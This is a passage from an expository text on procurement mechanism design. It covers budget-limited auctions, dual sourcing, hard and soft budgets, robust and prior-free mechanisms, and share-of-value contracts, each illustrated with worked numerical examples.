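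| €200,000 or more | Second-price auction | The same |

In the second row, a firm with a cost of €1.10 delivers about 93,000 doses for a budget of €140,000, whatever its rival reports. It would deliver the same quantity on average in a second-unit-price auction, but here the order never exceeds 100,000 doses. This rule differs from an ex post rule only in its honesty condition, because no firm loses money under it. A firm that knew its rival's cost was €1.90 would report just under €1.90 and deliver only 72,000 doses for the same money.

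The second-price auction costs €167,000 on average, so in the fourth row the agency keeps the auction's average payment for each report but moves money from purchases where the auction would exceed the budget to purchases where it would cost less. Belloni and colleagues prove that for any budget between €144,000 and €200,000, the best average rule must sometimes pay a firm that doesn't have the lowest cost. With this rule, a budget of €167,000 is as good as an unlimited one, and the agency's surplus averages about €333,000. With the ex post conditions, the same budget gives an average surplus of about €318,000, and the agency needs €200,000 to do as well as it would with an unlimited budget. With a budget of €150,000, the surplus averages about €310,000 under the average rule and about €298,000 with the ex post conditions.

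### How two suppliers come to share the job

For two suppliers, the best ex post rule in the middle range is the partial dual sourcing auction, which sometimes splits the budget between them. The agency can also meet the ex post conditions by running a second-price auction if the second-lowest cost is within b and a second-unit-price auction otherwise. Belloni and colleagues prove that this combination is never the best ex post rule in the middle range.

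The agency can run it by lowering the price from €2 while each supplier decides when to drop out. With a budget of €150,000, the two prices that matter are about €1.60 and €1.41.

| Costs | What happens | Doses | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.20 and €1.80 | One firm drops out above €1.60, and the auction stops | 83,300 from the firm that remains | €150,000 |
| €1.45 and €1.50 | Both drop out between €1.60 and €1.41 | 46,900 from each | €75,000 each |
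| €1.20 and €1.50 | One drops out between the two prices, and the other is still in at €1.41 | 100,000 from the firm that remains | €150,000 |
| €1.20 and €1.30 | Both are still in at €1.41, and the price falls until one leaves | 100,000 from the firm that remains | €130,000 |

Each supplier's best plan is to leave when the price reaches its own cost, whatever the other does. In the second row, the firm with a cost of €1.45 makes about €7,000 from the shared job. If it stayed in until €1.41, it would have to make all 100,000 doses for €150,000 and would earn only €5,000. A firm with a cost of €1.35 would make €11,700 from sharing and €15,000 from doing the whole job, so it stays in.

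Sharing is a form of pooling: every firm with a cost between €1.41 and €1.60 gets the same contract. Ironing also pools types, but it does so to deal with irregular cost distributions. Here the agency buys less from middling firms to get better terms from low-cost ones. Suppose the costs are €1.20 and €1.58. Under the combined auction, the cheaper firm receives €1.58 per dose, so the budget buys 94,900 doses and the firm earns about €36,000. Under partial dual sourcing, the firm would earn less than €19,000 if it claimed a middling cost and shared the job, so it accepts €1.50 per dose and a profit of €30,000, and the agency gets all 100,000 doses. The drawback is that when the costs are €1.45 and €1.50, the agency gets only 93,750 doses, while the combined auction would have delivered all 100,000.

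The net benefit is only about €350 on a surplus of nearly €300,000. The agency can run the combined auction without knowing the range of costs, but it needs to know the whole distribution to calculate the €1.60 and €1.41. A buyer who is unsure about the distribution would give up very little by using the simpler rule.

With three or more suppliers, the best rule is known when the conditions need to hold only on average, but not when they must hold ex post. Partial dual sourcing still meets the ex post conditions and beats the combined auction, though it may not be the best rule. The third-lowest cost limits how widely it pools.

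### Water for injection in Brazil

Belloni and colleagues set out to measure these differences with data from the Brazilian government's electronic purchasing system. They chose sterile water for injections, which the same two companies regularly competed to supply in 2015. Orders ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 units, at an average price of 1.77 reais. From the bids, they set costs between 1.50 and 2.30 reais. They assumed a demand of 5,000 units and a value of 10 reais per unit, roughly the price of getting the water at short notice. But the results table in their May 2018 draft is blank and marked "to be completed", and no later version seems to fill it in.

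Belloni and colleagues estimated a density for the costs, but the comparison can be worked out directly if costs are spread evenly over the same range. The next table shows the result for a budget of 9,760 reais, about the middle of the range where the best average rule is a mixture. Belloni and colleagues interpret the government's policy as a second-price auction with a reserve price at which the government can afford the full order.

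| Rule | Guarantee | Units bought, on average | Buyer's average surplus, in reais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government policy | Ex post | 4,060 | 32,900 |
| Combined auction | Ex post | 4,710 | 37,500 |
| Partial dual sourcing | Ex post | 4,710 | 37,600 |
| Best average rule | Interim | 4,840 | 38,600 |

Guarantees that hold on average are worth about 3% more to the government here than ex post ones. It would gain about 14% by accepting a smaller order when it can't afford the full one, without weakening any guarantee.

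Other buyers let the quantity vary. In 2020 the Austrian telecoms regulator bought mobile coverage for remote areas through a pay-as-bid auction, in which operators named the subsidy they wanted for covering a given number of municipalities. *Auctioning Off Budgets in Procurement* (Rottner, 2025) finds that auctions that fix total spending lower the buyer's costs compared with auctions that fix the quantity. When spending is fixed, a bidder that asks for a higher margin on one unit leaves less money for buying more of its units, so it has an extra reason to bid low.

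### A single supplier

With only one supplier, there are no rivals' costs to average over, so the interim and ex post conditions are the same. The budget ceiling still changes what the buyer should offer. In the vaccine example, Belloni and colleagues' result implies that an agency with €150,000 should offer all of it for 75,000 doses, a deal that even a firm with a cost of €2 per dose will accept. The agency gains nothing by offering a menu of different quantities.

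That result relies on a constant cost per unit. *Maximal Procurement under a Budget* (Immorlica, Wu and Lucier, 2024) lets the cost of each extra unit rise with output and assumes that the buyer cares only about output. One example is a donor who has pledged money for baby formula during a shortage. The best offer is a payment schedule that gives the whole budget to any supplier whose output reaches a threshold, and less for smaller outputs. The most efficient suppliers all produce exactly the threshold amount, since the buyer has no money left to reward further output. For some cost functions, the same set of suppliers does this whatever the size of the budget.

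If the buyer also values the money it keeps, it should ask for more output from the suppliers that receive the full budget and less from the others. Immorlica and colleagues note that the pooling disappears if the budget only has to hold on average.

### A budget that holds on average

Eden and colleagues study a buyer with either a soft budget, which limits spending on average, or a hard budget, which limits it in every outcome. The buyer purchases separate services, each with a known value and a single supplier who privately knows its cost.

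Suppose a library wants to digitise ten collections, each worth €1,000 to it. Each collection has its own contractor, whose cost is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €1,000. The library has €900. If that is a soft budget, it should offer each contractor €300. Each accepts with probability 0.3, so on average the library hires three contractors and spends €900.

The payment identity implies that, for a given chance of hiring a contractor, the library pays least on average if it hires only at the lowest costs. A take-it-or-leave-it price does this, so no other scheme beats fixed offers. Because the budget limits only the average total, the library can set each price separately once it has settled how much a euro of budget is worth. Ludwig Ensthaler and Thomas Giebe solved this problem in 2014 for a buyer who wants to maximize total value. Balkanski and Hartline (2015), in *Bayesian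 Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing*, extended the solution to irregular cost distributions, where the buyer may have to choose at random between two prices.

Eden and colleagues prove the same result for a buyer that maximises value minus payments, except that such a buyer may not want to spend its whole budget. The library would never offer more than €500, because higher prices cost it more than the extra acceptances are worth, so it would not spend more than €2,500 in total.

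With a soft budget, no BIC rule does better than posted prices, which are DSIC and ex post IR, so guarantees that hold only on average give the buyer no advantage. In the vaccine example, the difference between the two kinds of guarantee came from the ceiling on every purchase.

### A budget that holds every time

If the library's €900 is a hard budget, offering €300 to everybody at once is too risky, because there is a 35% chance that more than three contractors accept. The library can instead approach them one by one and stop when the money runs out. It then hires 2.44 contractors on average instead of 3 and gets 81% of the soft-budget surplus. With 100 collections and €9,000, it would get 94%, because the number of acceptances varies less relative to its average. More generally, Balkanski and Hartline prove that for a buyer that maximises value, the loss is at most proportional to 1/√k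 when no price exceeds 1/k of the budget.

Their guarantee does not cover a buyer whose prices are large relative to its budget. Suppose the library has one collection to digitise and €160. With a soft budget, it offers €400, which the contractor accepts 40% of the time, so it spends €160 on average but overspends every time it buys. With a hard budget, it can offer only €160, and its expected surplus falls from €240 to €134.

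Eden and colleagues have a mechanism that works for any mix of large and small prices. The buyer first computes the soft-budget prices, with no price allowed to exceed the budget. The buyer then divides the offers into expensive ones, which would take at least 42% of the budget, and cheap ones. If the expensive offers account for at least 53% of the expected surplus, the buyer makes only those, starting with the largest gain. Otherwise the buyer makes only the cheap ones, starting with the largest gain per euro. The buyer skips any offer it can no longer afford.

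The soft-budget prices cost no more than the budget on average, so when every price is at least 42% of the budget, the expected number of acceptances is at most 2.39. The first acceptance alone brings at least 38% of the surplus from those offers. With cheap offers, the buyer seldom runs out of money early. In the worst case, the mechanism achieves just over a fifth of the highest surplus possible for any DSIC and ex post IR mechanism under the hard budget, including mechanisms that use lotteries. If no price exceeds about 69% of the budget, the cheap-offer method alone guarantees a larger share. In proving this, Eden and colleagues corrected an error in one of Balkanski and Hartline's lemmas that didn't affect their main theorem.

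A fifth is the guaranteed minimum in the worst case, and the library with ten collections does much better. But a buyer that knows its suppliers' cost distributions may want the best rule rather than a guaranteed fraction. In *Ex-post Optimal Knapsack Procurement*, Jarman and Meisner (2017) look for the best rule among those without lotteries. In some settings, the buyer can run this rule as an auction in which prices fall and suppliers drop out. The prices fall together only if the projects are symmetric. Otherwise the buyer needs a separate price clock for each project.

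A supplier may also offer several services, each with its own private cost. *Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation* constructs a BIC and interim IR mechanism for this case that never exceeds the budget and secures about 32% of the value that the best BIC mechanism would. The buyer starts from an ideal rule that respects the budget only on average. It then approaches suppliers one at a time and scales down each one's average payment and chances of supplying each service by the same factor, which leaves incentives unchanged. However, the buyer draws the payment and the services separately, so a supplier may have to do the work and receive nothing. Suppliers get a much weaker guarantee here than in the mechanism of Eden and colleagues, though the problem is harder.

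### Promises without a distribution

All these rules rely on a prior over costs. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) started a line of work on buyers who have no prior and want as much value as possible for their budget. Eden and colleagues ask whether such a buyer can also secure a share of total welfare, meaning the value of the services minus the suppliers' costs. Their mechanism is DSIC and ex post IR, never exceeds the budget, and always achieves at least 1/(2 + √2), or about 29%, of the welfare possible if the buyer could see every cost.

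The mechanism ranks suppliers by value per euro of cost and adds them to a list in that order, as long as each new supplier's cost is within its share of the budget. The budget is split among the suppliers on the list in proportion to their value. Suppose ten suppliers with costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 each offer a service worth 10, and the budget is 12. With three suppliers on the list, each one's share is 4, so the supplier with a cost of 3 qualifies. Adding a fourth would reduce each share to 3, so the supplier with a cost of 4 does not qualify. The buyer hires the first three and pays each at most 4, so it can't overspend. Welfare is 24, compared with 30 if the buyer could see the costs and hire a fourth supplier.

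The list fails if one very valuable supplier would use up most of the budget, so the mechanism also identifies the supplier that offers the most welfare on its own. It hires only that supplier if it offers more than about 41% of the welfare the others could provide. Eden and colleagues show that no mechanism without lotteries can guarantee more than 1/(1 + √2), or about 41%, of the possible welfare, so their mechanism is fairly close to the limit.

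For the buyer's own surplus, no guarantee of this kind is possible, even with a single supplier. Eden and colleagues prove this with calculus, but a version with numbers shows the reason. Suppose the job is worth 1, the budget is 1, and a rule promises the buyer a fifth of what it could gain by seeing the cost. With one supplier, a DSIC rule amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it price, possibly drawn at random. (It could also pay a supplier that refuses, but that would only cost the buyer money.)

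If the cost is 0.9, the buyer could gain 0.1, so the rule has to earn it 0.02 on average. The supplier refuses any price below 0.9, and prices above 0.99 leave the buyer less than 0.01, so at least half of the 0.02 has to come from prices between 0.9 and 0.99. Those prices leave the buyer at most 0.1, so the rule must draw one of them at least 10% of the time. By the same argument, a cost of 0 requires a price below 0.9 at least 10% of the time, a cost of 0.99 requires one between 0.99 and 0.999 at least 10% of the time, a cost of 0.999 requires one between 0.999 and 0.9999, and so on. Eleven such ranges would need a total probability of 110%, which is impossible. A smaller promised share leads to the same contradiction with more ranges.

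This problem doesn't affect the welfare guarantee, because payments don't change welfare. A buyer who always offers 1 gets the job done whenever it costs at most 1, which achieves all the possible welfare, but the supplier keeps all of it.

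## Designing for beliefs the buyer does not know

A buyer usually has a rough prior over costs from buying similar jobs, but has no idea what the suppliers believe about one another, because past tenders record only their bids. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson objected that game theory takes such beliefs for granted (quoted in Chung and Ely 2004, *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*). He saw no harm in assuming that everybody knows the trading rules, but thought it a mistake to treat "one agent's probability assessment about another's preferences or information" as common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

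A supplier with correct beliefs about its rivals' costs can still misreport its own cost if common knowledge fails. In the running example, suppose A correctly believes that B's cost is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but thinks that B believes A's cost lies between 0 and 0.8. If B did believe this and expected A to report honestly, it would understate its cost by 0.1 under pay-as-bid. A therefore expects B to understate its cost, and with a cost of 0.7 it does best to report 0.65. If B in fact holds the correct belief and honestly reports a cost of 0.68, A wins the job despite having the higher cost.

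The standard result that first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue can also fail. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, describe a 2006 study of selling auctions by Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris, in which each bidder also gets a noisy private signal about its rival's value. Either format can then bring in more revenue than the other.

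### Costs and beliefs as separate secrets

A buyer who does not assume common knowledge must treat a supplier's cost and its beliefs as separate pieces of private information. The cost is the supplier's payoff type. Its belief type is what it believes about its rivals' costs, about their beliefs, and so on indefinitely. A type space specifies which combinations of payoff type and belief type each supplier may have.

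The usual model has one type for each cost, and that type's belief about its rivals follows from the prior. In the late 1960s, John Harsanyi saw that assuming less common knowledge amounts to using a larger type space. The largest is the universal type space, which pairs every cost with every consistent set of beliefs. It includes a firm with a cost of 0.7 that is certain its rival's cost is 0.9, and another with the same cost that is certain its rival's is 0.1.

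In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked when a buyer can make truthful reporting optimal in expectation in every type space. They found that in what they call separable environments, the buyer can do this exactly when it can satisfy ex post incentive compatibility. With private values, this condition is the same as dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC).

The ex post conditions imply the average ones under any belief, so only the other direction needs an argument. Suppose first that the award and the payments depend only on costs. Take a type space in which, for every possible cost *b* of supplier B, some types of A are certain that B's cost is *b*. Such a type averages over a single case, so the BIC condition becomes

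m(c, b) − c·q(c, b) ≥ m(r, b) − c·q(r, b)

This is the ex post condition for *b*, and repeating the step for every *b* gives all of them.

If the buyer lets payments depend on beliefs, it can take the payments that A's "certain of *b*" types receive when B's cost is indeed *b*, and use them as a payment rule that depends on costs alone. It can then build B's payments the same way from a second type space. The two sets of payments fit together because, under separability, nothing the buyer pays A limits what it can pay B. If payments between A and B have to balance, whatever A receives must come from B, and payments built from two different type spaces may not match. Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence fails in some of these cases.

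According to *Robust Mechanism Design*, an earlier version (Morris and Bergemann 2004), a buyer whose payments are unrestricted can use bets to take away whatever a supplier gains from having unusual beliefs. The buyer is then limited only by the need to keep suppliers from posing as types with the same beliefs but different costs. Neeman used such types to argue against full surplus extraction.

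The equivalence can also fail when the buyer would accept more than one outcome. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, gives an abstract example adapted from Bergemann and Morris, which a bridge can make concrete. The designer is either a specialist or a generalist, and the builder works best in steel or in concrete. All fees are fixed, and the firms' profits are:

| Firm | Arch, steel | Arch, concrete | Truss, steel | Truss, concrete | Standard, steel | Standard, concrete |
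|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist designer | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist designer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steel builder | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Concrete builder | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agency wants the builder's best material. It wants an arch or a truss from a specialist and the standard design from a generalist.

If honesty must be a dominant strategy, a specialist must get the arch in steel and the truss in concrete. Otherwise it would lose 1 and prefer to claim to be a generalist. But then a steel builder paired with a specialist earns 1 by reporting honestly and 2 by claiming to work in concrete.

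The agency can instead let the specialist choose the design and then the builder choose the material. The builder always earns 1 more in its own material, so it chooses that. The specialist picks the arch if it thinks a steel builder is more likely and the truss otherwise, so its expected payoff is at least 0.5. The agency gets a bridge it wants whatever anyone believes, although the specialist sometimes loses money.

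### A buyer who cares about the price

Bergemann and Morris ask whether a buyer can reach a given target. A buyer that wants to spend as little as possible has a different problem, because its best rule may depend on what suppliers believe, and it can ask them. Chung and Ely point out that this seems to contradict Wilson's advice. The less a buyer is willing to assume, the more questions it should ask, so one would expect it to use very complicated mechanisms instead of simple ones like the second-price auction.

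"Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms" (Chung and Ely, 2007) defends the use of these simple mechanisms by a seller, but its argument carries over to procurement. The buyer trusts its estimate of how suppliers' costs are distributed but knows nothing about their beliefs. It can use any mechanism, including one in which suppliers report their beliefs, as long as every type in the universal type space expects to do best by reporting truthfully and no worse by participating than by staying out. The buyer judges each mechanism by its lowest expected surplus over all the beliefs that suppliers might have.

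A DSIC and ex post IR mechanism gives the buyer the same expected payoff whatever the suppliers believe about each other's costs. Other mechanisms may earn more under some beliefs. But Chung and Ely prove that if the cost distribution is regular, then for any other mechanism there are beliefs under which it earns no more than the best DSIC and ex post IR mechanism, so no other mechanism has a higher worst-case payoff.

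Regularity here extends Myerson's condition to correlated costs. The buyer calculates each firm's virtual cost from the distribution of that firm's cost conditional on its rivals' costs. The distribution is regular if a firm that has the lowest virtual cost and is worth hiring still meets both conditions when its own cost falls. This holds if F/f rises with cost and costs are affiliated, which is a strong form of positive correlation.

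### The worst beliefs

The proof constructs one set of beliefs under which no mechanism beats the best DSIC one. A supplier with cost *c* has the same beliefs about its rivals that the buyer would have if it knew only that this supplier's cost was at most *c*. The lowest-cost type therefore has correct beliefs, and the other types' beliefs are somewhat inaccurate.

In the two-supplier example from the section on correlated costs, each supplier has a cost of 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, their costs match with probability 2/3, and the job is worth 1.5 to the buyer. If suppliers' beliefs are correct, entry charges earn the buyer the full surplus, 5/6. The best DSIC and ex post IR mechanism earns 3/4. It settles ties with a coin flip and pays the winner its reported cost, except that a supplier reporting 0.5 against a rival reporting 1 receives 0.75.

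In the worst case, a high-cost firm thinks its rival is equally likely to have high or low costs, but the true chance of a high-cost rival is 2/3. With correct beliefs, the firm would expect to break even on the entry charge. With these beliefs, it expects to lose 1/12, so it stays away. When both firms have high costs, which happens a third of the time, the buyer has nobody to hire.

The buyer could try to profit from the mistaken belief. Suppose it offers firms that report a high cost a bet in which they receive *x* if the rival's cost is low and pay *x* if it is high. A high-cost firm thinks this is fair, and the buyer wins *x*/3 from it on average. But a low-cost firm correctly expects to gain *x*/3 from the same bet, so the buyer has to leave it *x*/3 more profit to stop it from claiming a high cost.

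If the buyer reverses the bet, it can leave low-cost firms *x*/3 less profit, but it loses *x*/3 to high-cost firms. The two types are equally likely, so the buyer breaks even on average either way.

This result gives more than a worst-case guarantee. If a buyer thought suppliers held exactly these beliefs, no mechanism would give it a higher expected surplus than the best dominant-strategy mechanism. Chung and Ely call this a Bayesian foundation.

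The weak point of this argument is that it relies on strange beliefs. A high-cost firm's beliefs about its rivals differ from those the buyer would form on learning that firm's cost, so the buyer and the suppliers can't share a common prior. Chung and Ely acknowledge that for some cost distributions, no beliefs derived from a common prior would justify a dominant-strategy mechanism. They reply that it makes little sense to drop common-knowledge assumptions, as Wilson urged, and then insist on a common prior.

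### Where the defence fails

Without regularity, the Bayesian foundation can disappear. One of Chung and Ely's examples translates to a job worth 12. Firm 1's cost is 2 or 7, and firm 2's cost is 8 or 10, so firm 1 is always cheaper. The probabilities are:

| | Firm 1's cost is 2 | Firm 1's cost is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2's cost is 8 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Firm 2's cost is 10 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The best DSIC mechanism offers firm 1 a price of 2 and, if firm 1 refuses, hires firm 2 at 10. When firm 2's cost is 8, the buyer can be sure that firm 1's is 7 and would like to hire firm 1 at that price. It can't, because firm 2 wins with a report of 10 and so must also win with a report of 8, and the buyer pays 10 instead of 7. Chung and Ely prove that whatever the buyer assumes about the firms' beliefs, some mechanism with side bets earns more.

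But the better mechanism may change with the beliefs, so the example doesn't settle whether any single mechanism has a higher worst case. Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, found a setting where one does. They also extended Chung and Ely's theorem well beyond single-item auctions. Their main condition is that the lies a mechanism must deter form the same pattern whatever the award rule and the other bidders' reports. In a tender for one job, a firm is always tempted to claim the next higher cost, so the pattern is a simple chain. The extended theorem also covers some cases where bidders have both a private value and a limited capacity.

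The condition fails if nobody knows in advance who will buy and who will sell. *Essays on Mechanism Design* (Li 2017) gives an example with a broker and two traders. Suppose the traders are builders who each own half a load of steel. A full load is worth €18,000 or €38,000 to builder 1 and €10,000 or €30,000 to builder 2. The broker arranges a trade and keeps the difference between what one builder pays and the other receives.

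| Value to builder 1 | Value to builder 2 | Probability | Broker's profit, best DSIC rule | Broker's profit, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 3/8 | 4 | 4 or 6 |
| 38 | 10 | 1/8 | −6 | 4 |
| 18 | 30 | 1/8 | 6 | 6 |
| 38 | 30 | 3/8 | 4 | 4 |

The loss of 6 arises because builder 2 sells for 15 when the values are 38 and 30. If builder 2's value were only 10, it could claim 30 to get that price, so under DSIC the broker must pay it 15 as well. Builder 1 pays only 9.

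When builder 2's value is 10, the alternative gives it a choice. It can sell its half load for 5 in every case, or have the broker treat it as if its value were 30. Under the second option, it gains 10 if builder 1's value is 38 and loses 10 if that value is 18, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks each value is. Whatever it chooses, the broker makes at least 4, compared with an average of 3 under the best DSIC rule.

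### Doing better for free

In the comment *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, Tilman Börgers argues that even when the theorem holds, another mechanism can do at least as well as the best DSIC one under every belief and better under some. Being unbeaten in the worst case is then a rather weak reason to choose a mechanism.

A buyer can profit from differences in suppliers' beliefs by offering them side bets. Suppose three firms compete in a second-price auction. A thinks there is a 70% chance that C's cost is above 0.5, and B thinks the chance is 30%. The buyer offers A and B a bet with each other, which A wins if C reports a cost above 0.5 and B wins otherwise. Each stakes €10,000 and pays the buyer a €1,000 fee. Both expect to gain €3,000 after the fee, and the buyer collects €2,000 without any risk. A's and B's own cost reports don't affect the bet, and C has no stake in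 it, so reporting costs truthfully is still a dominant strategy for all three. If either A or B declines, the auction goes ahead without the bet.

The bet depends on A and B disagreeing even after each learns that the other wants to bet. If their beliefs came from a common prior, each would treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence against betting, and decline. Anyone who defends Chung and Ely's worst-case beliefs by rejecting the common prior therefore has to accept that bets like this are possible.

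The objection doesn't disprove the theorem, because the bets add nothing in the worst case. It also doesn't give a buyer much reason to drop the second-price auction, which is still at the core of the improved mechanism. A public agency could hardly take bets from its contractors, and the bet would give A a reason to pay C to report a high cost.

Some theorists have responded by looking instead for mechanisms that no other mechanism dominates in this way. Pavan lists this "undominated" approach alongside worst-case design in lecture slides on robust procurement, and the papers he lists include one by Börgers and two co-authors.

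Carroll suggests a different reason for preferring dominant strategies. A planner may also care about what traders spend on spying or on misleading each other, and a dominant-strategy mechanism gives them no reason to do either. In a simple model of two-party trade, Carroll finds that a dominant-strategy mechanism gives the best worst-case outcome for some parameter values. For others, it is better to let one party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

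Zhou (2025) generalises Chung and Ely's result to other problems with payments, and shows that majority voting is worst-case optimal for choosing between two alternatives without payments. Yamashita and Zhu (2022) study the corresponding question for ex post IC mechanisms when values are interdependent.

### When the buyer knows only an average

Chung and Ely's buyer knows the distribution of costs. Bachrach and colleagues instead consider a seller who knows only one or two averages, while the bidders may know the whole distribution. In procurement terms, a job is worth 1 to the buyer, and suppliers' costs are drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1. The buyer doesn't know this distribution, but knows the average of the lowest cost or of the second-lowest.

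For every distribution that fits the known average, Bachrach and colleagues work out what the best BIC mechanism would earn if everybody knew that distribution. The lowest of these figures is a ceiling on what any mechanism can guarantee, as long as suppliers can always avoid a loss. They show that a second-price auction reaches it, in some cases with a random price limit. For two suppliers, their formulas give:

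| What the buyer knows | Best rule | Guaranteed surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost averages 0.5 | Second-price with a random price limit | 0.21 |
| The same, but costs may be correlated | Second-price with a random price limit, drawn differently | 0.19 |
| Second-lowest cost averages 0.7 | Plain second-price | 0.30 |
| The same, but costs may be correlated | Plain second-price | 0.30 |

Two facts explain the last two rows. In a second-price auction, the buyer pays the second-lowest cost, so the buyer's average surplus is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 whatever the distribution. Any price limit below the job's value would lower the guarantee.

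If the buyer knows only the average lowest cost, the plain auction guarantees an expected gain of only 0.086. In the worst case, each firm's cost is 0 with probability 29% and 1 otherwise, so the buyer gains only when both costs are 0. A price limit helps when only one firm has a low cost, but costs might cluster just above any fixed limit. Drawing the limit at random spreads that risk. For two suppliers with independent costs, the best random limit is never above about 0.89 and is below 0.62 half the time.

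If the buyer knows the averages of both the lowest and second-lowest costs, the best choice depends on how strong competition is. When the lowest cost averages 0.5, the plain auction is best if the second-lowest averages less than 0.79, and the random limit is best if it averages more.

BIC mechanisms lose their advantage from known correlation here, because in the worst case the costs have no correlation to exploit. For example, if the buyer knows the average lowest cost, the worst case has one firm with an uncertain cost and rivals too expensive to compete.

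Real buyers usually know more than a single average, and Bachrach and colleagues present their cases as benchmarks. Small errors weaken the guarantees only slightly. If the buyer in the first row has underestimated the average lowest cost by 0.01, the proof implies that its guarantee falls by at most 0.007. Brooks and Du defend this kind of analysis more generally. They argue that designing for the hardest environments tends to produce simple mechanisms that also work elsewhere, though they discuss the weaknesses of the approach.

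### When ex post guarantees are out of reach

Everything since the bridge example assumes that each supplier knows its own cost. With interdependent values, the ex post conditions may demand too much. The 2006 theorem of Philippe Jehiel and colleagues shows that when suppliers' information has several dimensions, trivial rules are almost always the only ones that meet these conditions. If the buyer can't use lotteries, these are constant rules, which choose the same outcome whatever the suppliers report.

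Suppose an agency is choosing between a bridge and a tunnel, and two firms will each build half of it. Each firm knows several things that affect both firms' costs. Ex post incentive compatibility means that the extra payment each firm gets for a tunnel can depend only on the other firm's report. When the decision is on the borderline, both firms have to be indifferent between the bridge and the tunnel, or one of them would lie to change the decision.

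The agency can adjust B's payment based on A's report, but the same adjustment has to suit every type of B for which the decision is on the borderline given that report. If B's information has several dimensions, there are many such types, and A's information generally affects each of them differently.

The adjustment works if A's information changes B's cost by the same amount whatever B knows. The agency can then pay each firm for the effect of the other's information and choose based on what each firm's report implies about its own cost. This choice will sometimes be wrong because it leaves out how one firm's information affects the other's cost.

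The strict form of the theorem doesn't apply to a tender for a single job, because a losing firm doesn't care who wins. The buyer could, for example, use firm B's report to set a price for firm A and leave the job undone if A refuses. This is ex post IC, but B never gets any work, so it has no reason to prepare a careful report.

Carroll adds that ex post IC protects the buyer only against mistakes about what suppliers believe. The buyer still has to know what kind of information each supplier has and how it affects everyone's costs, and buyers rarely know this outside the private-values case.

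Worst-case analysis is still possible in these settings. Carroll describes work by Benjamin Brooks and Songzi Du on selling an object worth the same to every bidder, when the seller knows the distribution of that value but not what each bidder has learned about it. In the best mechanism, each bidder names a single number, and its chance of winning is proportional to that number, though the seller sometimes keeps the object. Dirk Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found that, among standard auction formats in the same model, the first-price auction guarantees the most revenue.

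## Buying without a prior

Under the ex post conditions, suppliers need to know nothing about their rivals, but the buyer may still need a prior to choose its prices. The second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, for example, is DSIC and ex post IR, but the buyer picked 1/2 because it believed that every cost between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If costs are in fact always above 0.6, no firm bids and the buyer never gets the job done.

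*Budget Feasible Mechanism Design* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2012) presents a rule in which the buyer draws an imaginary set of costs from its prior and uses them to guide what it pays. The rule is universally truthful, so suppliers don't need to trust the prior, but the buyer does because its guarantee about the value it gets holds on average over that prior.

With a single supplier, the interim and ex post conditions are the same, so the only remaining question is how well the buyer does without a prior.

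### Three ways to judge a rule

Suppose a job is worth 1 to the buyer and the only supplier's cost is between 0 and 0.8. The buyer names a price. If it could see the cost, it would gain 1 minus the cost, the efficient surplus. Without a prior it can't calculate an average gain, so it needs another way to compare prices.

The *worst-case payoff* is the lowest surplus the buyer could get. A price of 0.8 guarantees 0.2, and any lower price guarantees nothing because the supplier might refuse it. Under this criterion, only the highest-cost supplier matters.

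*Regret* is the efficient surplus minus the buyer's gain, and a minimax-regret buyer minimizes the largest possible regret. At a price of 0.8, the buyer gains 0.2 from a supplier with zero cost when it could have gained 1, so its regret is 0.8. At a price of 0.5, its regret is at most 0.5, whether it overpays a supplier with zero cost or loses one whose cost is just above 0.5. Every other fixed price has a higher maximum regret. This criterion gives most weight to cases where the possible surplus is large because the supplier's cost is low.

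The *competitive ratio* is the share of the efficient surplus that the buyer secures in the worst case. A price of 0.8 secures 20%, since the buyer keeps only 0.2 of a possible 1 when the supplier's cost is zero. A price of 0.5 secures nothing, since a supplier with a higher cost would refuse it. The buyer can get 38% of the efficient surplus on average, whatever the supplier's cost, by offering 0.8 with probability 38% and otherwise drawing a lower price from a suitable distribution. The ratio measures only shares, so losing half of a small surplus counts the same as losing half of a large one.

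The 38% depends on knowing that the cost is at most 0.8. If the cost could be as high as 0.999, the best ratio is 13%, and the ratio falls to zero as the highest cost approaches the job's value. This is why a buyer under a budget can't guarantee itself any fixed share of its possible surplus. A buyer that can vary the quantity it orders can do better.

### Paying a fixed share of the value

A city values *q* kilometres of fibre-optic cable at 2√*q* million euros. One firm can lay the cable, at a constant cost of *c* million euros per kilometre that only the firm knows. Bergemann and colleagues propose that the city pay the firm a fixed share of the cable's value and let the firm choose how much to lay.

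If the share is *z*, the firm earns 2*z*√*q* − *cq*, so it maximises its profit by laying *q* = (*z*/*c*)² kilometres. The city keeps 2*z*(1 − *z*)/*c*. If the city could see the cost, it would order 1/*c*² kilometres at cost and gain 1/*c*. The share therefore secures the city a fraction 2*z*(1 − *z*) of the efficient surplus, whatever the cost is. A larger share makes the firm lay more cable but leaves the city less of its value. The city's fraction is largest at *z* = 1/2, where it secures half the efficient surplus.

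With a cost of 0.1, for example, the firm lays 25 kilometres, worth 10 million. The city pays 5 million and keeps 5 million, and the firm makes a profit of 2.5 million. The total surplus is therefore 7.5 million, a quarter less than the 10 million that laying 100 kilometres would have produced. With a cost of 0.5, all these amounts of money are a fifth as large.

For a value of *q*^σ/σ, with σ between 0 and 1, the best share is σ itself and the buyer secures

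σ^(σ/(1 − σ))

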